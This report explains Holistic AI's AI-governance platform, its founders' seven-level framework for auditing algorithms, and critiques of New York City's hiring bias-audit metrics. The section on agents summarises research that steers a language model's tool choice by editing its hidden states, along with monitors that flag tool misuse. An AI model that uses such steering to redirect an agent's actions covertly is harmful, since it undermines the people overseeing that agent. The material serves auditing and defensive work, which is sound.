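# Holistic AI and its founders, Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama

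## The company, its founders and what it sells

Holistic AI sells software and audits to organisations that want to find, test and document the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) they use. The philosopher Emre Kazim and the computer scientist Adriano Koshiyama founded the company in 2020, after meeting at University College London (UCL), and still run it as co-chief executives. Its customers are mostly large firms, including an insurer, a staffing group and makers of consumer goods. Such firms use AI to match candidates to jobs, answer customers or sort claims, and these systems can discriminate, leak private data or fail. New York City and the European Union now require outside checks in some cases, which has helped to create a market for such companies.

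Since at least 2021, the founders have published papers and policy articles on how to audit and regulate algorithms, so in their academic work they argue for a practice their company sells.

### Two founders from different disciplines

Kazim and Koshiyama met at UCL in 2018, according to International Curators Forum's short profile, *Emre Kazim*. Kazim was then working in UCL's computer science department, where his job was to develop a response to AI ethics that drew on several disciplines. Holistic AI's *Emre Kazim* lists an MSci in chemistry, then an MA and a PhD in philosophy, from UCL and King's College London.

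Koshiyama brought the technical expertise. He took his PhD in computer science at UCL, worked in research and development at Goldman Sachs's AI labs and spent part of his doctorate at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, according to Holistic AI's *Adriano Koshiyama*. FStech's *Speaker profile* adds that he had also been a data scientist in retail, finance and recruitment. Holistic AI was incorporated on 20 October 2020 and is registered under IT consultancy and other IT services, according to *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED (12962678)* from Companies House, the British company register.

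Both men sit on expert groups at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that drafts widely used AI principles. Kazim's biography also lists the AI safety institute of NIST, the American standards agency. This work gives them expertise that customers will pay for, but it also means they advise on rules while selling help with following them. Many consultants do the same, though it is worth keeping in mind when reading their policy work.

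Descriptions of Holistic AI have changed over the years. FStech's profile introduced it as an "Algorithm Auditing and Assurance company", and the Curators Forum called it a start-up with software for auditing and risk management. The company now calls itself first an "AI governance platform" and lists audits lower among its offerings than it once did.

### Audits, assurance and software

In an algorithm audit, the algorithm's owner or an outsider assesses whether the algorithm is safe, lawful and ethical. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, liken this to a financial audit, but they still called algorithm auditing a novel field, without the long-settled standards that financial auditors check accounts against.

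An audit may lead to assurance, which is a declaration, based on an assessment, that a system meets a particular standard or law. If the audit goes badly, no assurance follows.

An AI governance platform is software that an organisation uses to list its AI systems, assess their risks and monitor them. In *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), an interview published by the technology research and advisory firm Gartner, the analyst Lauren Kornutick says a platform should also enforce the organisation's policies while the systems are running. Gartner expects spending on these platforms to reach $492 million in 2026, which is small for business software, and to pass $1 billion by 2030.

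A supplier's duties and interests differ depending on whether it sells software, advises a client or audits one. A customer that buys the platform runs it with its own staff, who choose the tests and approve the results, and the supplier does not vouch for any of the systems. An adviser helps the client fix its systems and, like the client, wants them approved. An auditor also owes a judgement to somebody else, perhaps a regulator or a job applicant, and must be free to fail the client. A firm that does two of these things for the same client may end up auditing its own work.

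Holistic AI has sold both software and audits. In April 2025 the product menu on its *Press Releases* page listed the governance platform and "AI Audits" separately. The distinction is less clear in the company's publicity. According to one headline on that page, an AI product from the software firm Caseware had achieved a "positive evaluation" from the Holistic AI Governance Platform, which makes the output of a software tool sound much like assurance. Both founders' biographies also name Wikimedia alongside ordinary corporate customers. The company audited Wikimedia's encyclopedia, Wikipedia, under EU law, and the biographies don't specify whether Wikimedia bought anything else.

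### One customer on the platform

Suppose an insurer buys the platform and has only three important AI systems: a model that forecasts costs, an assistant that answers customers, and an agent (a program that takes actions on its own) that sorts incoming claims. These are the sample entries on Holistic AI's homepage, *AI Governance that Accelerates Transformation*. The insurer's risk managers know about the model and the assistant, but the operations department built the claims agent without telling them. The industry calls a system like this shadow AI.

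The first job is to find it, and Holistic AI's *What is AI Discovery?* describes how. The insurer gives the platform read-only access to the places where its staff build and run software, such as the code store GitHub, the data platform Databricks and Amazon's cloud. The platform scans them for "artifacts", meaning individual traces of AI such as a notebook of training code, a saved model file, a live address that returns predictions or a log of calls to a language-model provider. It sorts the artifacts by type and gives each a provisional risk level. It then reconciles them by grouping those that belong to the same system. The claims agent's code may be on GitHub, its model on Databricks and its live service at Amazon, and the platform has to count these as one system instead of three.

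The platform produces a list that records each system's type, owner, technical details, risk level and compliance status. Holistic AI's *Enterprise AI Inventory* distinguishes a registry, which holds what people remembered to write down, from an inventory, which holds what actually exists. That is a fair point against spreadsheets, but it overstates what the software can do. The platform can find only AI that the insurer has connected to it or that leaves a trace in a connected source. A claims handler who pastes a customer's letter into a free chatbot on a private phone leaves no such trace. The number of available connections is also unclear, since Holistic AI's own pages give it as more than 15, more than 20 and over 30.

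When the claims agent appears on the list, the platform can automatically assign it an owner and start its risk assessment. Holistic AI divides the risks into bias, robustness, privacy, transparency, efficacy (whether the system does its job) and security. The insurer also needs to know the agent's legal category, because the EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The homepage's sample inventory marks the claims agent "High", the customer assistant "Limited" and the forecasting model "Minimal". Holistic AI says these ratings are based on a system's actual characteristics, not on a self-assessment questionnaire. However, its product page, *An End-to-End AI Governance Platform*, lists "Qualitative Assessments" among the tools. Software probably can't work out from code alone what a refused claim means to the person who made it, so someone at the insurer presumably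 has to supply that information.

Testing comes next. A counterfactual bias test gives the claims agent the same claim twice with one detail changed, such as the claimant's name, and compares the answers. Other tests check for invented facts, abusive language or leaks of the agent's hidden instructions. For systems made of several agents, the platform maps the agents, their tools and the data that passes between them, so the insurer can test the whole chain. The company also offers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

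A system that passes in March can go wrong by September, because the world it works in changes. The platform therefore watches for drift, a shift in the data going into a model, in its predictions, or in the relation between the two. One of the measures Holistic AI names is the population stability index. It sorts the data into bins and compares each bin's expected share $e_i$ with its actual share $a_i$:

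$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

If half of all claims were under £1,000 when the insurer tested the agent, and only 40% are now, the two bins give about 0.022 and 0.018. The total is 0.04, and by a common rule of thumb anything under 0.1 is too small to worry about. The other measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses no bins and takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Both measures can show that the data has changed, but not whether the agent has become unfair. An agent that was unfair from the start would set off no alarm if the data stayed the same.

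The company has added what it calls Guardian Agents for systems that act on their own. One kind monitors these systems and raises alerts. The other can step in when a system crosses a limit the customer has set, for example by blocking its access to a tool or capping its spending.

In the last step, the platform matches the insurer's controls to the articles of the AI Act or to other rulebooks and assigns repair work. The insurer gives the approvals itself, and the platform records who approved what and when. It uses all this information to produce reports for the board, a regulator or an outside auditor.

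Holistic AI has published more about Allegis Group, an American staffing company, than about any other customer. In the press release *Allegis Group Achieves Enterprise-Wide AI Governance and Unlocks Millions in Cost Savings*, Henry Fieglein of Allegis recalls that the group had vetted about 145 AI systems and then "found 500 to 600 additional AI-related domains and tools being used". The two counts are not directly comparable, because a web domain is not an AI system, but the gap is large enough to explain why a company would pay for discovery.

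The other results in the release need more caution. Holistic AI reports that Allegis halved the number of its high-risk AI projects and cut the time for a bias audit from 6–8 weeks to 48 hours. It also reports that Allegis lowered its insurance premiums by moving away from default "high risk" classifications. Holistic AI attributes the fall in high-risk projects to early intervention, but without the underlying figures, an outsider can't tell how much of it came from safer systems and how much from reclassifying projects.

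### Investors, customers and offices

Three investors in Holistic AI are on public record. GeekWire reported in 2023 that Tola Capital, a Seattle venture firm, had used its new $230 million fund to invest in the company. Mozilla Ventures (2024), the investment arm of the group behind the Firefox browser, announced a stake that March but did not give the amount. It had started two years earlier with $35 million for all its investments, so the stake is unlikely to have been very large. NDTV reports that Premji Invest, the investment firm of the Indian billionaire Azim Premji, has also backed Holistic AI. The Star's *DeepMind alumni raise US$200mil funding round for Holistic AI* (2024) is about a different company, a Paris start-up that former DeepMind scientists set up to build AI models.

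Lists of Holistic AI's customers differ by source. Kazim's biography lists Allegis, the insurer Mapfre, Michelin, Unilever, Wikimedia and the AI firm Writer, while a company announcement from June 2026 adds eBay and the drug maker GSK. AI Magazine's *Holistic AI* (2026), a brief profile in the September issue, notes that the company "claims" Unilever, Siemens and Starling Bank as users. A listed customer may have a contract covering its whole group or may have bought a single audit.

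Holistic AI lists addresses in San Francisco and in Bedford Square, London. NDTV described it as a London business, but AI Magazine puts its headquarters in California. Holistic AI (2026) announced on 25 June that Vahé Torossian had joined its board. He had spent 31 years at Microsoft and had been president and then deputy chief executive of the software company Builder.ai. Torossian is also a venture partner at Tola Capital, one of Holistic AI's investors, so he is not an independent outsider. Kazim said that Torossian's experience would help the company expand globally.

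### Gartner's ranking

In June 2026 Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a chart that places vendors by their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. Holistic AI was the only one of the 13 vendors in the Challenger quarter, which is for vendors that do well on execution but less well on vision. According to the website of OneTrust, a competitor that Gartner classed as a Visionary, the chart shows IBM, Truyo and ServiceNow as Leaders and Holistic AI just to the left of their quarter.

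A companion report scores the products on 13 capabilities and for four typical uses. Holistic AI says it scored 3.90 out of 5 for AI risk and compliance, the highest of the 13 vendors, and 3.81 for governing AI agents, among the top three. Its announcements don't give its scores for the other two uses. On its download page, the company promises readers the "strengths and cautions" that Gartner identified, but it repeats none of the cautions. Its position on the chart suggests that at least one of them concerns its vision, but this is a guess.

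Gartner's analysts counted over 100 vendors of AI governance products and judged that few of the products meet the needs of large organisations. Kornutick warns that a start-up's product may fit a customer better, but that a larger company may buy the start-up, leaving customers unsure whether the product will continue. She also cites a survey of 360 organisations in which those with a governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. Organisations that already take AI governance seriously are probably the ones that buy platforms, so the software may explain only part of the difference.

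Kornutick says that "point-in-time audits are simply not enough." This is sensible advice for a company that wants to stay within the law while its systems change every week. But a rejected job applicant has only the employer's word for the result, however often the employer runs its own software on its own systems. An outside audit is meant to give the applicant better evidence.

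## The founders' framework for auditing algorithms

The quality of that evidence depends partly on how much of the system the auditor can see. In *Towards algorithm auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues divide an auditor's access into seven levels, from hearing how developers built a system to seeing everything inside it. *Royal Society Open Science* published the paper in May 2024, and an earlier version had circulated since 2021.

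The paper has 22 authors, whose affiliations include UCL, Holistic AI, Cisco, the London Stock Exchange, Britain's tax authority and Unilever, a Holistic AI customer. They predict that governments, businesses and the public will require algorithm audits much as they require financial ones, and that a new industry will supply them. The forecast, which suited the founders' business, has partly come true in New York City and the EU, though Gartner expects the growth to be in software that customers run themselves.

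### Four activities and four risks

The framework covers four activities. Development includes building and documenting the system. In assessment, an auditor tests how the system behaves. Mitigation means repairing the faults, and the auditor then tests again. Assurance comes last and covers only the rules that the auditor checked, so a hiring tool that passes a bias audit may still break privacy law. The team repeats this limit in the OECD's *Towards algorithm auditing*, a short overview of the paper.

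Including mitigation in an audit is awkward because it combines the adviser's job with the auditor's. Koshiyama and colleagues assume that the auditor will recommend repairs and then audit the system again. Financial auditors face legal limits on selling advice to the companies they audit. Koshiyama and colleagues borrow the comparison with finance but don't settle whether or how a certifying body should differ from the auditor.

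The auditor looks for four kinds of risk. Take a lender whose model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Robustness, in the paper, includes ordinary accuracy as well as resistance to tampering. If $x$ is an applicant's data, $f(x)$ the prediction, $y$ what actually happened and $L$ a penalty for errors, then the expected loss is the average of $L(y; f(x))$ over all applicants. Adversarial risk replaces each applicant's penalty with the worst one that a small change $\delta$ to the data could cause:

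$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(y; f(x+\delta))\right]$$

A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, for example if applicants can turn a refusal into an approval by splitting one debt between two accounts.

Bias can come from old lending decisions, from having too little data on a minority, or from a variable such as neighbourhood that stands in for race. Leaving out the sensitive variable doesn't solve this. In the paper's mortgage example, sex was not an input, but income and loan amount mattered much more to the model's decisions on women than on men.

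Explainability concerns whether people can understand a decision well enough to contest it. American lenders already have to give reasons, usually no more than four, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The privacy risk is that somebody could extract personal data from the model or find out whether a particular person's records were in the training data.

### Up the seven levels with a credit model

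At Level 1, process access, the auditor has no access to the lender's model. The auditor uses checklists and asks questions about how the model was developed, such as where the data came from and who can overrule a refusal. The lender discloses very little and gets little detail back, and the auditor has to trust that the answers describe the model in use. The authors think this is probably enough for low-stakes systems, and they also classify audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) as Level 1.

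Level 2 lets the auditor query the model with made-up applicants. The auditor can raise one applicant's income from £20,000 to £60,000, keep everything else the same and see how the prediction changes, or search for a trivial change that reverses it. The lender only has to open a connection to the model and perhaps list its variables, so it shares no customer data. But the made-up applicants may be nothing like the real ones, so the auditor can show that the model can produce unfair predictions for young people, but not how often it does.

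With Level 3 access, the auditor also sees the real applicants' data that the lender used to train and check the model. If the model approves 60% of older applicants and 45% of younger ones, the auditor can measure that gap. The auditor can also build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original and is easier to explain. This level requires the lender to share customer data under a legal agreement. The auditor still doesn't see what happened to the loans, and so can't say much about whether the model's predictions are right.

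At Level 4, the auditor also sees the record of who repaid their loans. The authors give credit scoring as the typical application of this level and place New York City's bias-audit law here too. The auditor can measure the model's accuracy, check whether it falls as the economy changes, and build a rival model for comparison. The lender hands over more data but still reveals nothing about the model's inner workings.

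The repayment record also makes a different test of bias possible, which is whether the model makes the same mistakes about each group. For this Koshiyama and colleagues give the average odds difference (AOD):

$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B) + (\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B)\right]$$

In the lender's case, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good payers the model approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters it approves. Suppose it approves 70% of good payers and 20% of defaulters among younger applicants (group A), and 80% and 30% among older ones (group B). Both gaps are −0.10, so the AOD is also −0.10, which means the model is stricter with younger applicants.

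Now suppose the model approves 30% of young defaulters and 20% of older ones, while the rates for good payers stay the same. The gap in false positives is now +0.10, the gap in true positives is still −0.10, and the AOD is zero. Yet the model is less accurate for young people than for older ones, because it rejects a larger share of those who would repay and approves a larger share of those who wouldn't. An auditor who reported only the AOD would give it a perfect score. Reporting both gaps is safer, as is averaging their absolute values, which gives 0.10.

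A further problem with credit is that the lender has no repayment data for applicants it refused. The auditor has to estimate whether they would have repaid or leave them out, and they are the people most likely to have a complaint.

At Level 5 the auditor can change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training, without knowing what type of model it is. If a slight change to them sharply widens the gap between young and old, a routine update could make a fair model unfair. The authors see little intrusion on intellectual property at this level, but they also say that the auditor could, under certain assumptions, retrain the model, which the lender might reasonably consider a considerable intrusion.

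Level 6 also shows the auditor the learning goal, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. The auditor might find that the lender counts one default as ten times worse than refusing one good customer, which would explain many refusals. Retraining the model while weighting these errors differently would show how much accuracy a fairer version would lose. The lender reveals its commercial priorities but not the model's design.

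*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives a real example of why the learning goal matters. Around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public heard about it only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify or drop it.

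Level 7 is "white-box" access, in which the auditor sees everything the developers see, including the model's type and architecture. The auditor can run every test on the actual system with few assumptions, question the choice of model and recommend specific repairs. The lender reveals all its technical secrets and may need agreements on confidentiality, data and intellectual property. The paper therefore describes this level as more suitable for internal auditors or in-house consultants.

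The framework's typical application for Level 7 is the self-driving vehicle, where errors can kill, and the oversight it pairs with that level is internal auditing. The auditors with the most access are therefore the ones the public has the least reason to believe. Verma, Padh and Thelisson write in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Confidentiality agreements could allow an outside auditor the same access.

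### Trading one risk against another

Reducing one risk can increase another. To show how a designer might handle this, Koshiyama and colleagues plot many configurations of an algorithm by accuracy and statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. They then require statistical parity to be within 0.1 of zero and accuracy to be at least 0.53. Only three configurations meet both conditions, and the designer can choose among them.

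The numbers are illustrative. If half of all borrowers defaulted, an accuracy of 0.53 would barely beat tossing a coin. The method is useful for narrowing the options, but the result depends on the limits, which the paper proposes taking from business and end users, industry practice, standards or regulation. A lender that sets its limits after seeing the plot can pick ones that its preferred model already meets, so an auditor should ask when the lender set them.

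Sometimes one change helps with two risks. In another example, the authors drop every variable whose importance to the model falls below 0.025, which cuts the number from 20 to 8. The model becomes easier to explain and needs less personal data, but they warn that it may also become easier to reverse-engineer.

### How much access is enough?

Cen and Alur, both computer scientists, compare four kinds of access instead of ranking access on a single scale. An auditor might see the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the trained parameters) or the finished model. The same data or procedure can produce many different models, so in their view only the finished model gives firm evidence of how a system behaves. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model.

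By that standard, a Level 1 audit is not enough. But they accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice, both of which a Level 1 auditor can ask about. An auditor of the lender's model probably needs both documents and queries, although the seven-level scale makes documents look like a poor substitute for queries.

They also treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the lender treats two groups alike, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. This takes into account the quantity of evidence, which the seven levels leave out. If the auditor tests 100 people from each group and the model approves 60 of one and 50 of the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, so it could easily be chance. With the same access and the same rates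 but 400 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.035, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a newer scale for companies that build the most advanced models. Its four assurance levels tie access to the length of the audit and the auditor's confidence. At the lowest level, the auditor typically spends a few weeks or months querying several versions of a model, can switch some safety filters on and off, and reads a limited amount of internal information. At the third, an outside lead auditor works with the company for years, has white-box access and may examine any area of concern. Giving an outsider white-box access is nearly the opposite of reserving it for insiders, and it seems the better rule for systems that could do great harm.

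Koshiyama and colleagues survey and classify auditing methods in their paper, which they call a "first step". They do not try to measure whether audits reduce harm. That would require comparing audited systems with similar unaudited ones and counting the wrongful refusals, leaks or failures in each. Lenders plausibly fix more biases when somebody measures them, but an auditor can miss the bias, or the lender can ignore the report.

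The tools are another weak point. Verma and colleagues describe a field without standard tools or metrics, in which developers often treat documentation as optional. This is a problem for any audit that depends on documents. The founders' framework also relies on automated testing at most levels, and a poor tool may report a clean result only because it missed the problem. The practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted evidence about the AI agents that helped them test other systems, such as whether the simulated attacks were up to date and how reliably the software detected failures.

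### From predictive models to agents

The framework suits a credit model because the auditor can compare each prediction with a repayment or a default. When a language model writes a letter to a refused applicant, the auditor has no single correct answer to compare it with. If the lender lets an AI agent pay out loans, an auditor who tests past outcomes may not find a mistake until after the money has been paid.

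The founders and their colleagues have since worked on such systems. dblp's publication list, *Adriano S. Koshiyama*, includes SAGED (2025), a method for building bias tests for language models. Both founders wrote it with Zekun Wu of UCL and Holistic AI and five others. *Annotrace* (2026), a paper on labelling the recorded steps of AI agents, cites AgentGraph (2026), by Wu, both founders and six others. AgentGraph turns such records into graphs for analysis and robustness tests.

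The work that best extends the framework is *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examines a model's internals before the model acts. It studies how a model chooses a tool, meaning an outside function such as sending an email or looking up a share price. Koshiyama is one of the seven authors, but Kazim is not.

For each tool, they take two or three example requests and record the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the network, just before it starts to answer. The average of these is the "tool vector", $\bar{h}$. To predict which tool a new request needs, they find the tool vector closest to the request's own hidden state. To push the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add part of the difference between the two vectors, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

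$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

They tried this on eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and a list of 15 invented tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs. The push switched the model to the chosen tool in 56–78% of pairs, depending on the model. Without it, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs, so the vectors capture something that affects the choice. On real tools from one test set, ToolBench, the success rate was only about a third, and the method never switched the model between near-synonyms such as "send email" and "send message".

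For an auditor, the more useful result is a warning of likely mistakes. If a request lies about equally close to two tool vectors, the model is more likely to choose wrongly. The warning's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong call as riskier than a random right one, was between 0.61 and 0.78 on four models. That is better than chance, which is 0.5, but each model made only 13 to 61 errors, and Wu and colleagues did not set a threshold for stopping a call. When they let the vectors override the model's choices on twenty airline tasks, the change in success rate ranged from a 30-point fall to a 5-point rise. A person might use the signal to decide which calls to check, but it should not be used to choose the tool.

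Outside research has found stronger signals for related errors. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports the same kind of score at 0.98–1.00 on Qwen3 models for calling a tool that didn't apply or failing to call one that was needed. The scores are not directly comparable, because deciding whether to use a tool is probably easier than choosing among several similar ones.

Reading hidden states takes something close to Level 7 access. A lender that rents a closed model from another company usually can't grant this, because it can't see inside the model either. The seven levels are based on one owner deciding how much to reveal, but here the lender and the model's maker would both have to agree. Wu and colleagues got about equally good warnings from the probabilities the model gave to each tool's full name. These take longer to compute, but they may be a workaround, because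 a supplier could share them without giving access to the whole model.

### Five criteria in the OECD catalogue

Holistic AI also built the four risks into its product. The OECD's *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes five criteria "derived from Koshiyama et al (2021)": bias, efficacy, robustness, privacy and explainability. The entry adds efficacy, which the paper had counted under robustness, and uses robustness to mean only resistance to attack. Separating the two makes sense because a credit model might resist every attack and still predict badly. Holistic AI has since replaced explainability with transparency and added security, which the paper had also counted under robustness.

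For language models, the entry lists standard tests, simulated attacks, human review and comparison with laws and standards. It also lists fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour through further training. Fine-tuning is a form of mitigation, so the product, like the paper, combines mitigation with assessment. The entry omits the seven access levels, which matter less to customers testing their own systems. The OECD does not vet or endorse the tools in its catalogue, and the entry has no use cases from customers.

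## New York City's bias-audit law

The founders forecast that governments would make algorithm audits compulsory, and New York City was the first to require them for a commercial product. Its *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools, which are programs that score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023 after two postponements. By then Holistic AI was preparing to sell audits under the law, and four of its researchers, including Koshiyama, had argued in a published paper that the city's way of measuring bias was unreliable.

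### What an employer must do

An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The employer has these duties even if it bought the tool from a vendor. However, the vendor may commission one audit for all its customers, as the Holistic AI researcher Airlie Hilliard (2024) explains in *Navigating New York City's Local Law 144*.

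Many tools fall outside the law. According to the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, the law covers a tool only if it is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's choice. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) objected that an employer could avoid audits by using two tools and weighting them equally. Its public comment appears on *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), a page run by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

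The audit's main result is the impact ratio. If $r_i$ is the rate at which the tool favours group $i$, then

$$\text{IR}_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

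A ratio of 0.8 just meets the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which American federal agencies generally treat any lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. A small gap between groups can fail the rule while a much larger one passes. Fred Oswald of Rice University told the city that selecting 1.5% of one group and 2% of another breaks it, a gap of half a percentage point, while selecting 76% and 95%, a gap of 19 points, does not.

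Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or set any other limit. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies with the law if it publishes that number. The employer may still be breaking the city's discrimination law, which a different agency enforces.

### Two ways to measure a score

The impact ratio is simple to calculate when a tool gives a yes-or-no result. Many tools instead give a score, say from 0 to 100, so the city had to define a group's "rate" for them. Under its first draft of the rules, in September 2022, the ratio was a group's mean score divided by the mean score of the highest-scoring group.

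On 23 October 2022, Holistic AI commented that an auditor can learn little from a mean if the scores have outliers or form two clusters. It also warned that impact ratios are problematic for small samples, and asked whether auditors had to combine sex with race. The city's second draft replaced the mean with the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample.

In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that neither version of the city's metric reliably detects bias. Suppose two groups both average 50, but the first group's scores have a standard deviation of 6 and the second's 14. If the scores follow a bell curve, the means are equal and half of each group is above the median, so both versions give a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores 60 or more, about 4.8% of the first group and 23.8% of the second pass, an impact ratio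 of 0.20. With a pass mark of 43, the second group is at a disadvantage instead, with an impact ratio of 0.79.

In another of their examples, the weaker half of each group scores around 30, and the stronger half scores around 70 in one group and 80 in the other. The ratio of mean scores is 0.91, and the median metric is about 1. If the stronger halves have a standard deviation of 4, about 5% of the first group and 45% of the second would reach a pass mark of 75.

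The ratio of means is also flawed because it depends on the scale. Means of 42 and 50 give a ratio of 0.84, but if the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio rises to 0.95 even though every candidate keeps the same rank.

Filippi and colleagues propose looking at every possible cut-off. Let $\text{IR}_i(p)$ be group $i$'s impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share $p$ of all candidates, and let $\pi(p)$ be how likely the employer is to reject that share. Their two metrics are

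$$\text{AucDI}_i = \int_0^1 \text{IR}_i(p)\,\pi(p)\,dp \qquad \text{PfDI}_i = \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\left[\text{IR}_i(p) \ge 0.8\right]\pi(p)\,dp$$

AucDI, the area under the disparate impact curve, is the average impact ratio over all cut-offs. PfDI, the probability of fair disparate impact, is the chance that a randomly chosen cut-off satisfies the four-fifths rule. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Both metrics equal 1 for a tool that gives every group the same distribution of scores. The team provisionally treats a value under 0.8 as a warning.

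They give every cut-off equal weight, which is convenient but unrealistic. The hospital group NYU Langone told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, or about 29 for each. A tool that picks its interviewees probably rejects far more than half of the applicants, so high cut-offs should count for more. According to the paper itself, a well-chosen $\pi(p)$ could drastically improve both metrics.

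### The test on real candidates

A recruitment company gave the team candidate scores from ten models, along with the sex and ethnicity of the 77,460 candidates. The company passed anyone who scored at least 50, so the researchers could compare the city's median metric with the impact ratio at the real cut-off. Ten models and two characteristics made 20 comparisons. In four, all on ethnicity, one measure fell below 0.8 for some group while the other did not.

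| Model | Group | Ratio of means | Median metric | Real cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | Black | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Predictor 2 | Asian | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Predictor 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Predictor 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Predictor 3 is the clearest case of the median metric missing a bias. Candidates of two or more ethnicities score 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off that decided who went forward. Predictor 5 shows the same pattern. Predictor 1 is a weak example because its two figures, 0.800 and 0.786, are almost the same and happen to fall on either side of the 0.8 threshold. Predictor 2 shows the opposite error, since the median metric, at 0.799, flagged a bias against Asian candidates that did not exist at the real cut-off.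 The ratio of means flagged no group for any of the four predictors.

These results, all from one company's data, support the criticism of the city's metrics better than they support the replacements. AucDI missed the problem in predictors 3 and 5, because a good ratio at some cut-offs can hide a bad one at others. PfDI flagged both, but it also flagged the Asian candidates in predictor 2, who did well at the real cut-off. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the city's median metric and the real cut-off led to the same decision about whom to flag.

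Filippi and colleagues recommend calculating an ordinary impact ratio at the cut-off when the auditor knows it. Their metrics are for cases with no fixed cut-off. They don't claim that these metrics always find bias, and they would report several measures together. They also suggest a statistical test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which Holistic AI's platform uses to watch for drift. For the two bell curves above, that test would give a largest gap of about 0.19.

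The city kept the median in its final rules of April 2023, which define the scoring rate as the share of a group that scores above the sample's median (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). On the company's other points, the final rules require auditors to combine sex with race, and the 2% exemption partly addresses the problem of small samples.

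Holistic AI had a commercial reason to want more elaborate audits, but others with no such reason made the same criticism. The NYCLU had warned in 2022 that a tool can look fair at one cut-off and unfair at another. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own.

### How Holistic AI audits a hiring tool

Holistic AI described its method in *Holistic AI: NYC Bias Audits*, a case study that the UK government published in September 2023. The client supplies data and a description of its tool. Holistic AI's platform calculates the impact ratios using the city's formulas and highlights any below four-fifths. The company uses these results in its recommendations to the employer or vendor. It then hosts the public summary, gives the client a longer private report and helps draft the notices to candidates.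 If clients want, it also examines their internal controls against bias.

The case study offers "independent, impartial audits" and lists as a benefit that clients can "shape how it is presented in the report and summary of results", where "it" is the client's system. The stated aim is an accurate product description, which is reasonable, since the client knows its product best. But candidates read the same summary and can't tell which sentences came from the client.

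One of the vendors Holistic AI audited was Sense, which sells recruitment software. In HRTech Cube's *Sense AI Products Pass Bias Audit Conducted by Holistic AI*, Koshiyama says that Sense "passed these tests successfully". The law has no pass mark, so he was presumably referring to the four-fifths rule. The announcement contains no impact ratios, but according to it, Sense's customers will receive the results and can pass them on to candidates. Sense also wrote that the audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues criticise that statement because the public version of the audit did not include the number of applicants in each group or show whether any had missing demographic data.

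Other summaries do contain figures, but with a disclaimer. Holistic AI's *2024 Audit Summary of Results* (2025), which the staffing firm Inspyr Solutions has on its website, states that the report "may not be relied on by any person, other than an Addressee". Auditors commonly limit their liability in this way, but the law requires employers to publish the summary for the benefit of job applicants, who are not addressees.

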